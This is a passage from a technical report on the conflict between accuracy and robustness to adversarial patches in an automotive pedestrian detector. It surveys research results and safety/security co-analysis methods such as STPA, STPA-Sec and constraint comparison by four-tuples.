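$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\max_{x' \in A(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term penalises wrong outputs on unaltered images. The second penalises any difference between the output for an unaltered image and the output for its worst altered version, whether or not either output is correct. The weight $1/\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts.

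Zhang and colleagues trained the same network with ten different weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with pixel changes of up to 0.031 (about 8/255). Newer models have far better scores, but the pattern is still useful:

| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% |
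| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points and raised robust accuracy by 11.2, a loss of about 0.16 clean points per robust point gained. Raising it from 4 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.4, a loss of about 3 clean points per robust point. In the same experiment on handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 99.2% while robust accuracy rose from 91.1% to 95.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to the easier task.

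A developer who sets $1/\lambda$ for the pedestrian detector is in effect choosing between the 7% limit and $\beta$, whether or not the safety and security teams have discussed it. The method makes this choice explicit, but it gives no reason to prefer one value over another and doesn't prove that the choice is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues describe a task where it is unavoidable, in which the correct label depends on a single feature and alternates between intervals as wide as the largest change the attacker can make. The most accurate classifier has no natural error on this task, but an attacker can always fool it. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. This example doesn't show whether real images with different labels lie that close together.

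### The case that nothing forces the trade-off

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched each of four image datasets for the most similar pair of training images from different classes. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference at any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ cannot turn two images more than $2\varepsilon$ apart into the same image.

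In CIFAR-10, the closest pair was 0.212 apart, almost seven times the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.031. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the distance was 0.094, about three times $\varepsilon$. In a subset of ImageNet, a large photo collection, it was 0.180, or 36 times the $\varepsilon$ of 0.005 used in experiments on that subset. These figures exclude a few duplicate images with contradictory labels and some very noisy ones (three examples out of more than 73,000 in SVHN).

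Yang and colleagues then prove that if all classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier exists that makes no errors on clean images or on images changed by up to $r$. It assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. For example, if an attacker changes a pedestrian image by less than $r$, the changed image is less than $r$ from the original, which is a known pedestrian image. Every image without a pedestrian is at least $2r$ from the original and therefore more than $r$ from the changed image, so the classifier still assigns the changed image to "pedestrian".

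This is consistent with both Tsipras and colleagues' proof and the striped example, because the classes in those tasks are not separated. The weak features in the first task follow normal distributions, which have no upper or lower limit, so examples of the two classes can lie arbitrarily close together. Yang and colleagues argue that separation is the more realistic assumption for images and conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

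Trained networks still show the trade-off, and Yang and colleagues attribute this to poor generalisation, meaning that a network does much better on its training images than on new ones. With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was about 93% on the training images but only 43.5% on the test images. Clean accuracy was 99.8% on the training images and 83.5% on the test images. The network was therefore both accurate and robust on the images it had trained on, but this performance did not carry over to new ones.

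They also tested dropout, a common technique against this problem that switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, adding it to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both improved, the network trained without dropout cannot have been at a limit where improving one requires reducing the other. However, ordinary training with dropout still reached a higher clean accuracy of 96.7%, and on CIFAR-10 dropout slightly reduced the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training.

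A shortage of data could explain the poor generalisation. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) illustrates this with two groups of points in a plane. Many lines separate the groups and so classify every point correctly. If the attacker can shift points as far as the separation allows, only one of these lines is also robust, and a learner can find it only with examples from the edges of both groups. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data. For the pedestrian detector, the edge examples would be images in which a person is barely recognisable, such as someone crouching behind a bicycle at dusk, and these are rare in ordinary driving data.

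Yang and colleagues' argument has gaps that matter for cars. They measured distances between classes in finite, carefully selected datasets, and two classes that look separate in 50,000 images may touch in the billions that a fleet of cars records. Even if a perfect classifier exists, that doesn't mean anyone can train it. Yang and colleagues warn that success on selected benchmarks may create a false sense of security, and that small pixel changes are only a small part of the possible attacks. They name self-driving cars as a case that needs a much broader notion of robustness.

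### A proof for estimators that track a vehicle

A proof from control engineering supports the opposite view for a different part of the system. Software that controls a vehicle usually combines camera measurements into a running estimate of positions and speeds. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, studied estimators that follow a fixed linear rule:

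$$\hat{x}(t+1) = A\hat{x}(t) + K\big[\,y(t+1) - CA\hat{x}(t)\,\big]$$

The estimator predicts the next state, $A\hat{x}(t)$, from the previous estimate and a model of how the vehicle moves. It then corrects this prediction by adding $K$ times the difference between the camera measurement $y(t+1)$ and the predicted measurement $CA\hat{x}(t)$. The matrix $K$ determines how strongly the camera measurement affects the estimate.

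If the measurement noise is as expected, the $K$ that gives the smallest average squared error is called the Kalman gain. At the other extreme, setting $K = 0$ discards the camera's measurements, so a change in their noise does not affect the estimate. Al Makdah and colleagues prove that between these two extremes, every improvement in accuracy increases the smallest achievable sensitivity to a change in the noise.

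In a simulation of a vehicle following a set path, the Kalman filter kept the vehicle closer to the path under the expected noise, but a less accurate but more robust filter did better when the noise variance was 25 times as large. The same trade-off appeared with camera errors simulated for clear and rainy weather.

The proof is strict, but it doesn't establish that making the detector robust must reduce its accuracy. It applies to an estimator with a constant gain, which cannot give the camera more weight in clear weather than in rain. A more flexible estimator might do better. The proof also concerns the average effect of a change in noise, which, as Al Makdah and colleagues point out, differs from the effect of a single worst-case manipulation.

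Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, model an attack more closely by letting an adversary alter the measurements, within a limit on the total change. They found that the trade-off is more severe in systems whose measurements contain little information about the state. An accurate estimator then has to amplify small differences in the measurements, which also amplifies the adversary's changes. A braking system that estimates a distant pedestrian's walking speed from a few pixels could plausibly have this problem, even with a perfect detector.

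### What robust classifiers cost today

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy but omit how accurate an ordinary model would have been. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, added this comparison for 186 robust image classifiers published between 2018 and 2024. All the robust scores come from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attack methods. The last column compares each model with an ordinarily trained network of the same or a closely related design:

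| Task | Attack set | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean difference in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Each pixel value by up to 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Total change ($\ell_2$ norm) of up to 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Each pixel value by up to 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet | Each pixel value by up to 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

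The averages include old models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, which is 5.9 points below the best ordinary model, and a robust accuracy of 75.3% for changes of up to 8/255. The most robust ImageNet model has a clean accuracy of 78.8%, about 12 points below the best ordinary model, and a robust accuracy of 62.1% for changes of up to 4/255. Part of each gap in clean accuracy comes from the design and training data of the best ordinary models, so the gaps overstate how much clean accuracy is lost to robustness itself.

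Comparing robust and ordinary models of the same design is fairer, but for about half of the models Bunzel had to use a related design because no score was available for the exact one. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterpart, each by 0.4 points. One was an ImageNet model, and Bunzel's ImageNet baselines use an older training recipe, so a baseline trained with a better recipe might reverse that result.

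The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the task and the attack set. On CIFAR-10, the loss for the weaker attack set in the second row of the table is less than half the loss in the first row. Robust accuracy is also harder to achieve against a stronger attacker. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 47% for changes of up to 8/255, 22% for up to 16/255 and 11% for up to 32/255.

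Better training recovers some of the loss. *Generalist++* (2025) raised the clean accuracy of a robust ImageNet model from 64.0% to 65.5%, and its robust accuracy against pixel changes of up to 4/255 by 0.9 points. Yi, Lai and Li (2026), in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, suspect that training on some altered images does more harm than good. Real photographs make up a tiny part of all possible pixel patterns, and an attack can move an image along this part or away from it. They train on the half of the altered images that move furthest along it and use the unaltered originals for the rest. They report higher clean accuracy without a loss of robustness to small pixel changes.

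Such gains favour Yang and colleagues' explanation for at least part of the loss. But they are small compared with the remaining differences, which not everyone expects to disappear. *FrameShield* (2025), a paper on detecting unusual events in video, calls the trade-off intrinsic to robust optimisation.

### Detectors and printed patches

A classifier assigns one label to a whole image, but a pedestrian detector must also locate each person. Researchers usually score detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which rises as a detector finds more of the objects and falls as it makes more false detections. It ranges from 0 to 100%, but it cannot be compared with the classification scores above.

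Ordinary detectors do very badly against patches. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), a patch designed against the widely used detector YOLOv9 reduced the detector's mAP to 6.95% on the INRIA images. In that test the attacker knew the type of detector, which makes the attack easier.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reviews adversarial training schemes, which train detectors to withstand adversarial noise, and notes that all of them reduced accuracy. RobustDet, a detector with a modified design, did better than these schemes on both clean and attacked images, but its mAP was still at least 20 points lower under attack.

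On narrower tasks, making a model robust can reduce its accuracy on clean images very little. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tested defences for a stop-sign detector against several kinds of computed image changes, and reports scores of 99.4% to 99.5% on clean images. Stop signs vary much less in appearance than pedestrians, though. Training against a single attack often improved robustness to that attack but reduced it for others, while training against a mixture gave more balanced results.

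To protect clean accuracy when training against printed patches, *IPG* (2025) uses equal numbers of clean and attacked images. This seems sensible, but Tsipras and colleagues' experience with mixed batches suggests that it may not remove the loss of accuracy.

The trade-off also appears without adversarial training. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) protects driving detectors against physical patches by generating varied copies of a detector, trained only on clean images. One setting controls how complex the variations can be. Accuracy on clean images was highest at 32, but raising the setting made patches on stop signs more effective, so *AdROD* uses 4.

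Wu and colleagues also describe an increase in false alarms. A patch often lowers the detector's confidence in an object without reducing it to zero, so a lower confidence threshold can recover a hidden stop sign, but it also makes the detector report more objects that are not there. Choosing this threshold for the pedestrian detector is another decision about priorities, because a more robust detector could stay within the 7% limit on misses but exceed the limit of one false alarm per thousand images.

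### When the conflict is unavoidable

Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict depends first on which attacks the model has to withstand. The conflict is unavoidable if, for example, an attacker may cover any part of a pedestrian with printed material. A large enough print could show exactly the road behind the person, making the image identical to one of an empty road. No detector can give the right answer for both, however its developers train it. To be robust to this attack, it would have to report a pedestrian on every such stretch of empty road, and the car would brake unnecessarily.

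A badge-sized patch leaves almost all of a pedestrian's body visible, and people would still recognise the pedestrian. This suggests that the image contains enough information for a detector to be right with or without the patch. The distances Yang and colleagues measured don't prove this, because they apply to small changes to every pixel, while a patch changes a few pixels completely. But no known proof rules out such a detector. For small patches, the conflict most likely comes from the limits of present methods and data.

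The conflict becomes unavoidable at some patch size between the badge and the full-body print, but nobody has determined that size for pedestrian detection. The patch size in the security requirement therefore affects how hard it is to reach $\beta$ and can also determine whether any detector could meet both requirements.

A project team can't wait for researchers to find that point. It has to choose among the detectors it can train now, and most published results suggest that the more robust ones will be somewhat less accurate. Engineers can calculate how much space an authentication code takes up on a CAN bus before they build anything, but to find out how much accuracy a more robust detector loses, they have to train several versions and test each on the same clean and attacked images. A new training method or a better dataset can change the size of that loss.

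## Finding conflicts with STPA-Sec and constraint comparison

Most procedures for finding conflicts start before there is anything to train or test, when the teams have only a design and a list of requirements. This makes sense because rewriting a requirement is cheaper than redesigning a product. But it only works if the written requirements show the conflict, and they may not show the one between the detector's accuracy and its robustness.

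In a typical procedure, the safety and security teams analyse how the system could cause harm, write constraints to prevent it, and then compare the constraints in pairs.

### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT. Older methods mostly look for components that can break. *STPA Handbook* also includes accidents caused by unsafe interactions between components, even when no component has failed. STPA therefore treats safety as a control problem, in which an accident happens because nothing kept the system within safe limits. This suits the detector, which can overlook a pedestrian even when no part of the car is faulty.

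Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, describe the four steps. Applied to the emergency braking system, they could go like this:

1. *Define the losses.* The engineers list what must not happen, such as the death of a pedestrian or of someone in a following car. They then identify hazards, the conditions that can lead to a loss. The car might not slow down for a pedestrian, or it might brake hard on a clear road. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, for example "the car must brake when a pedestrian is in its path".
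2. *Model the control structure.* The engineers draw a diagram of what controls what and which feedback each controller receives. The braking software and the driver can both operate the brakes. The radar and the camera provide the software with information about the road ahead.
3. *Identify unsafe control actions.* For each command in the diagram, the engineers ask when it would be hazardous.
4. *Identify causal scenarios.* They ask why a controller might act unsafely, and they change the design if the answer shows a weakness.

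For the third step, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, list four standard types of unsafe control action. The examples apply them to the brake command:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command causes a hazard | The software does not brake for a pedestrian in the car's path |
| Giving the command causes a hazard | The software brakes hard on a clear road with another car close behind |
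| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software brakes when the pedestrian is already too close |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | The software releases the brakes because the detector loses sight of the pedestrian |

The fourth step often leads to the controller's *process model*, its information about the thing it controls. VTT, a Finnish research centre, describes a controller as an element that receives feedback from sensors and uses a control algorithm and a process model to decide which action to give and when. In the braking system, the process model mainly records whether something is ahead, how far away it is and whether it is a pedestrian. The detector supplies the last item. In one causal scenario for the first row of the table, a pedestrian is in the path but the process model contains no pedestrian, so the software correctly follows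 its rule not to brake.

STPA does not rate risks. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) concludes that STPA and the HARA complement each other, because STPA covers hazards that arise without any component failure and the HARA supplies the risk analysis. An STPA constraint requires the car to brake for a pedestrian, for example, but does not specify how often it may fail to do so. This omission hardly matters for a door lock, but for the detector it means that the constraints leave out both of the detector's limits.

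### Adding an attacker

William Young and Leveson extended STPA to deliberate interference and called the result STPA-Sec. It has similar steps to STPA and, according to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020), focuses on controlling a system's vulnerabilities instead of avoiding threats. Analysts start from unacceptable losses and work back to the ways an attacker could cause them. They do not need a list of likely attackers first.

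For the braking system, the losses, the control structure and the unsafe control actions can stay as they are. The analysts add causal scenarios in which someone prints a pattern that hides a pedestrian, or alters the network's weights before the supplier delivers them. Low sun, a reflective jacket and an adversarial patch all appear as causes of the same unsafe control action, so the analysts don't have to decide which standard covers a cause before listing it.

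Ivo Friedberg and colleagues combined STPA and STPA-Sec in STPA-SafeSec, which adds explicit security constraints and maps the abstract control diagram to real components. According to *Towards combined safety and security constraints analysis* (Pereira, Hirata and colleagues, 2017), the method also lists attacks on the integrity and availability of those components. An arrow labelled "camera reports pedestrian" would become a lens, an image sensor, a data link, a processor and a set of network weights, and the analysts would check each for possible attacks. They could still miss the printed patch, because its wearer doesn't tamper with any of these parts. To find it, they would have to treat the scene in front of the lens as part of the attack surface.

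Critics of STPA-Sec mostly object to how much it leaves to the analyst. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) reports that it lacks guidance on finding causes in the security domain and does not include types of loss unrelated to safety. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* makes a similar criticism, citing data confidentiality as one neglected issue. Schmittner, Ma and Puschner examined the method's shortcomings in *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016). *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) calls the limitations they found in a real automotive case "significant".

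STPA-Sec neglects confidentiality, but this matters little for the detector because the loss in question is a collision. Its lack of guidance is more serious because an engineer who has never heard of adversarial patches is unlikely to think of one unprompted. Schmittner and colleagues added guide words such as "tampered feedback", which help somewhat, but an engineer might check the camera's cable for tampering without considering a patch on a pedestrian's jacket.

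When engineers combine STPA with STPA-Sec, they analyse security after the safety risk analysis, as part of the search for causes. *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* examines whether analysing security first would reveal more safety risks. The order probably makes little difference for the detector, because a safety team will already have listed both of its errors, the miss and the false alarm.

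Pereira and colleagues point out that STPA-Sec doesn't describe how the safety and security teams should share information to detect conflicting constraints, and that STPA-SafeSec doesn't mention how safety and security constraints relate. A team can therefore apply either method correctly and never check the constraints against each other.

### Comparing constraints in pairs

Pereira and colleagues build on a 2013 dissertation by John Thomas at MIT, who automated the search for conflicts between safety requirements and other functional requirements. Thomas defines a conflict as a situation in which it is hazardous for a controller to provide a control action and also hazardous not to provide it. For an action $a$ in a context $c$:

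$$\text{conflict}(a, c) \iff \text{providing } a \text{ in } c \text{ is hazardous, and so is not providing it}$$

If a pedestrian steps onto the road while a lorry is following the car too closely, the software violates one constraint whatever it does. Braking hard may cause a rear-end collision, and not braking may kill the pedestrian.

Thomas did not consider security constraints, so Pereira and colleagues extended his approach. The safety and security teams first meet to agree on the system's boundaries and the losses they want to prevent, then work separately. The safety team uses STPA, and the security team uses the first two steps of NIST SP 800-30, a US guide to security risk assessment, to identify threats and vulnerabilities. The teams then compare their constraints.

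To make a comparison by computer possible, they write every constraint as a four-tuple consisting of:

- the *source*, the person or device that can act;
- the *type*, either "must provide" or "must not provide";
- the *action*;
- the *context* in which the constraint applies.

Pereira and colleagues tried the scheme on a revolving door with a metal detector, of the kind that banks use. A security guard can lock or unlock it with a remote control or a key. The hazards include an armed person getting into the bank and a door that stays locked during an emergency. The safety team's analysis produced 12 unsafe control actions and 12 safety constraints. On the security side, 7 threats led to 9 vulnerabilities and 10 security constraints. There were therefore 120 pairs of safety and security constraints to compare, and the scheme automatically found this conflict:

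| Part | Safety constraint | Security constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Security guard | Door system |
| Type | Must provide | Must not provide |
| Action | Unlock the door | Unlock the door |
| Context | During an emergency | During an emergency |

The safety constraint requires that people can escape a fire through the door, and the security constraint requires that nobody can exploit the confusion to get in. Pereira and colleagues resolved the conflict by giving the door separate lanes for entry and exit.

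The two constraints name different sources, the guard and the door system. A program that looked for identical sources would have missed the pair, even though the door cannot be both locked and unlocked. Pereira and colleagues don't spell out their matching rule, but a plausible version would ignore the source and compare the other three parts. For constraints $(s_1, t_1, a_1, c_1)$ and $(s_2, t_2, a_2, c_2)$:

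- the constraints *conflict* if $a_1 = a_2$, $t_1 \neq t_2$, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ can occur together;
- they *reinforce* each other if $a_1 = a_2$, $t_1 = t_2$, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ can occur together;
- otherwise they have no direct relation.

Pereira and colleagues use "reinforcement" to mean that similar features, or even the same one, can satisfy both constraints. The teams can then handle the constraints together and save work.

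Comparing only the wording of the contexts can miss conflicts. One of the revolving door's safety constraints requires the system to unlock the door in an emergency, and another forbids unlocking it while an armed person is in the entrance lane. The descriptions of these contexts have no words in common, but a fire can break out while an armed person is in the lane. Someone who knows the building has to tell the program that both can happen at once.

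Pereira and colleagues show that the scheme can find a conflict, but they present only one as an example and do not measure how many it missed or wrongly reported. A human reader would also have noticed this conflict quickly. The case for automation is stronger in large systems, because each safety constraint is paired with each security constraint, so 200 safety constraints and 150 security constraints would produce 30,000 pairs. Pereira and colleagues were also applying their approach to a flight management system, and their preliminary results showed that doing the integrated analysis by hand was practically infeasible.

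### A checklist and a classification

A pairwise comparison can only find conflicts between constraints that someone has written down. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, take a different approach and list areas in which the usual practices of the two fields tend to clash. Their taxonomy follows a system's life from requirements to design, operation and maintenance, with a separate part on risk assessment. The last column of this selection adds invented examples from the braking system:

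| Area | Safety practice | Security practice | Possible conflict in the braking system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Use several different systems so that no single failure is fatal | Avoid complicated supply chains, which give attackers more ways in | A second detector from another supplier |
| Updates | Revalidate the system after every change | Install updates quickly as new threats appear | Retraining after someone publishes a new adversarial pattern |
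| Timing | Avoid unpredictable delays | Add random delays to protect encryption | Encrypted camera data that arrives too late to brake |
| Incident response | Keep the system working in a reduced form | Possibly switch it off and restore a backup | Disabling emergency braking after an attack |
| Estimates of likelihood | Use records of past failures | Expect the likelihood to change with attackers' knowledge and motives | A miss rate measured in ordinary traffic |

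Menon and Vidalis intend the list to prompt further analysis and stress that an entry does not mean a particular system has the conflict. They also suggest defence in depth as a general response, which means accepting a weakness in one place and adding protection elsewhere.

The taxonomy has no entry for training a learned component. It includes artificial intelligence only because security monitoring tools increasingly depend on it, while safety standards do not recommend it for the most critical systems. It would be easy to add a row stating that safety engineers train for ordinary conditions, security engineers train for manipulated inputs, and improving performance on one may worsen performance on the other. With a checklist, engineers can find a conflict that nobody could derive from the wording of the requirements, provided that someone has met it before.

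*From Bouncing Break-ins to Frictional Firewalls* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, 2025) classifies interactions between requirements, using a small logical model of a system and a vehicle-brake example. It starts from the requirements that a HARA and a TARA produce. Some security features compromise a safety requirement, and some sets of requirements cannot be satisfied together. The classes generalise feature interaction, the software engineering term for functions that work well separately but interfere with each other when combined.

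Arnaboldi and colleagues consider whether requirements remain satisfied when the system changes. Retraining changes the detector, so one that met the clean-accuracy requirement before adversarial training may violate it afterwards. Arnaboldi and colleagues suggest that understanding such interactions can help engineers revise a design or an implementation, even if they use no formal methods. For the detector, this would mean checking both requirements again after every training run.

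### When both teams ask for the same thing

Pereira and colleagues did not apply their scheme to a learned component. As an invented example, suppose the safety team analyses the missed pedestrian and writes that the braking system must brake when a pedestrian is in the path. The security team analyses the printed patch and writes the same sentence. As four-tuples, both constraints are:

(braking system, must provide, brake command, pedestrian in the path)

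The type, action and context all match, so the scheme classifies the constraints as reinforcing. This is correct for the car as a whole, because braking for the pedestrian satisfies both teams. But it is misleading for the detector, because the teams would expect the same feature to satisfy both constraints, while the developers may find that every network they can train fails one of the two limits.

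More precise contexts don't solve the problem. The security team could write "pedestrian with a printed patch in the path", which is a special case of the safety team's context. But both constraints would require the same action, so the result would still be reinforcement.

Adding the two limits on misses, 7% and $\beta$%, is also not enough, because they don't contradict each other. To find the conflict, the teams also need to know which combinations of miss rates the developers can achieve. Let $F$ be the set of achievable pairs $(m_c, m_a)$, where $m_c$ is the miss rate on clean images and $m_a$ the miss rate under attack. The requirements conflict in training if

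$$\text{no pair } (m_c, m_a) \in F \text{ satisfies both } m_c \le 7\% \text{ and } m_a \le \beta.$$

Suppose the developers have trained three versions:

| Version | Misses on clean images | Misses under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary training | 5% | 80% |
| B, some adversarial training | 7% | 30% |
| C, more adversarial training | 9% | 20% |

If $\beta$ is 30%, version B meets both limits and there is no conflict. If $\beta$ is 20%, A and B miss too many pedestrians under attack, and C misses too many in clean images. If the developers then collect better data and train a version with miss rates of 6% and 18%, the conflict disappears. The four-tuples are the same in all these cases. The set $F$ depends on the data, the training method and the size of the network, none of which appear in the constraints.

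*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) also points out that Pereira and colleagues' approach treats safety as a question of control rather than reliability, which is how likely a system is to break down or make errors. A comparison without probabilities works reasonably well for the revolving door, because a guard either can unlock it or cannot, but the teams' disagreement over the detector is about probabilities.

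*Plenty to FRET About* (2026) translated the requirements for a dressing-assistance robot into a formal language and found similar limits. Some requirements overlapped but imposed different obligations. For example, one told the robot to adapt its movement when the user moved, and another set a time limit for corrective action. When two requirements have identical formal wording, *Plenty to FRET About* recommends checking the original requirements and their hazards before treating them as equivalent. This advice would help the detector's teams if they also compared causes, because both analyses identify the same collision as the hazard, but one team traced it to poor light and the other to a printed pattern. Comparing causes would at least show the teams that they need two sets of test images.

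### A pedestrian and a decoy

The scheme can also miss a conflict when the constraints do demand opposite actions. In another invented case, an attacker places a life-sized cardboard figure on the road to make cars brake. Borg and colleagues rated unnecessary braking as possibly fatal, so the security team forbids it:

| Part | Safety constraint | Security constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Braking system | Braking system |
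| Type | Must provide | Must not provide |
| Action | Brake command | Brake command |
| Context | A real pedestrian is in the path | Only a decoy is in the path |

The types are opposite, but the contexts exclude each other because a real person is either in the path or not. Under the scheme, the constraints therefore do not conflict, and an ideal system would satisfy both.

The braking software, however, has no direct access to the difference between a person and a decoy. It can only use its process model, which depends on the sensors. Let $o(x)$ be all the sensor data that the software receives in situation $x$. If there is a situation $x_1$ with a real pedestrian and a situation $x_2$ with a decoy for which

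$$o(x_1) = o(x_2),$$

then the software must act the same way in both and will violate one of the constraints. This is the reverse of the earlier case in which a person wears a print of the road behind them. Real sensor data is never exactly identical, but the same problem arises if the differences are too small for the network to learn.

The revolving door had this problem too, since Pereira and colleagues note that people usually find it difficult to tell whether an emergency concerns safety, security or both. The scheme found the conflict because the safety and security constraints both used the word "emergency". If the safety constraint had used "during a fire" and the security constraint "during a robbery", the comparison might have treated the contexts as separate, although a guard who heard only an alarm would still have found it difficult to tell which was happening.

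Engineers can avoid part of the problem by describing contexts by what the controller can observe. Both constraints on the braking system would then apply when "the camera image shows a human figure ahead", and the scheme would report a conflict. The teams could then look for other information that separates the two cases, such as the way the figure moves or a reading from another sensor.

This works for a cardboard figure because an engineer can imagine it. With a learned detector, images that lead to the same output may have nothing in common to a human observer. An attacker could find a pattern that looks like random colours but that the network classifies as a pedestrian. The braking software's process model would then have the same entry for this pattern as for a real person. No engineer could write down that context in advance without searching for such patterns by computer, which again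 requires a trained network.

### STPA applied to learned components

Many researchers have applied STPA to systems with learned components, but apparently without finding a conflict between clean and robust accuracy. Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 such papers. Their table lists security as a concern in only five, and only two papers modelled the development process as well as the system in operation. Qi and colleagues consider this neglect of development a gap because a network's errors may come from its training data, design or training procedure, and engineers cannot fully understand these causes by watching the finished system.

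Qi and colleagues' own method, DeepSTPA, adds the missing stages to the control diagram. It treats developers as controllers whose actions include designing a network, choosing its settings and testing it. The diagram also shows the network's layers. Qi and colleagues demonstrate the method on an emergency braking system in which a network learns through trial and error when to brake. They write each unsafe control action in four parts (source, type, action and context), as Pereira and colleagues do. Examples include a developer setting the wrong training parameters and a layer extracting too little information from its input.

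DeepSTPA did identify one trade-off in training. A network that learns by trial and error has to balance trying new actions against using the best action it has found so far, and one of the resulting safety requirements is to maintain this balance. The case study reports no conflict between accuracy and robustness, but the example shows that the method can identify training trade-offs if the analysts already know about them. From their own qualitative comparison, Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more comprehensive than ordinary STPA, but they also rate it as slower and more difficult.

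Work on automotive perception comes closer to the relevant attacks. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) reports that Ghosh and colleagues applied a TARA to the perception of automated vehicles and considered adversarial attacks on traffic signs. Qi and colleagues' survey lists this 2023 work among the applications of STPA and gives its results as requirements and new architectures. Sharma, Flores and colleagues (2019) used STPA to derive design requirements for autonomous emergency braking, in an analysis the survey classifies as covering both safety and security. These results specify what the system should do. To find the detector's conflict, someone would also have to ask how meeting one requirement compromises another.

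The STPA example in ISO/PAS 8800 is in Annex E, which is informative. In ISO's August 2024 draft, the example takes up about five pages, goes through the four STPA steps and ends with safety measures. None of its headings concerns attackers or a comparison of requirements.

*UniSTPA* (2025) criticises earlier studies for concentrating on separate modules of conventional automated driving systems. Some newer systems use a single network to turn camera images directly into driving commands. In a conventional system, an engineer can draw the pedestrian detector as a box in a control diagram, but a single-network system may have no separate detector. A constraint on detecting pedestrians would then apply to the same weights as constraints on steering, speed and everything else the network does, so many more conflicts would be possible in training.

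Recent work on medical devices focuses on how attackers get false data into a learned component. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) automates parts of STPA-Sec with language models and databases of known vulnerabilities. The tool identifies the technologies in a device and its accessories, looks up their vulnerabilities and generates attack scenarios. In a test on five devices cleared by the US regulator, 63.2% of the vulnerabilities it retrieved were correct. Hallajiyan and colleagues report 95.3% accuracy for the attack scenarios, but they relied partly on a language model to judge them.

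Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, report that 11 of 15 devices they had examined were susceptible to false data. An attacker might, for example, alter the readings that a glucose meter sends to software that calculates insulin doses. A manufacturer can respond by securing the connection or warning customers about a vulnerable meter. Neither response changes the network's weights, so conflicts with clean accuracy don't arise in this approach. The approach would also be of limited use against a printed patch, because the camera and its connections work normally and a database of software vulnerabilities doesn't list printed patches.

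Hong and colleagues likewise treat the learned component as unreliable and design safeguards around it. One of their examples of an unsafe control action is an output check that suppresses correct answers. SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images could do this by rejecting a correct detection of a pedestrian in unusual clothing. STPA can find this kind of conflict because the check and the detector are separate parts of the control diagram, so engineers can ask what happens when one overrides the other. In adversarial training, by contrast, the protection and the function it may impair are in the same weights.

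A combination of DeepSTPA and the four-tuples might make the training conflict visible. Neither paper tries this, but the teams could write constraints on the developers instead of the car:

| Part | Safety constraint | Security constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Developers | Developers |
| Type | Must not provide | Must provide |
| Action | More adversarial training | More adversarial training |
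| Context | It would raise clean misses above 7% | Misses under attack are above $\beta$% |

The types are now opposite and the action is the same. If both contexts can occur together, the situation fits Thomas's definition, because continuing the adversarial training and stopping it are both hazardous. Version B in the earlier example is in this situation when $\beta$ is 20%. It misses 30% of pedestrians under attack, and the additional training that produces version C raises the clean miss rate to 9%. Developers using the scheme would find the conflict only after training version C and measuring it.

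## Settling conflicts by priority and by rewriting requirements

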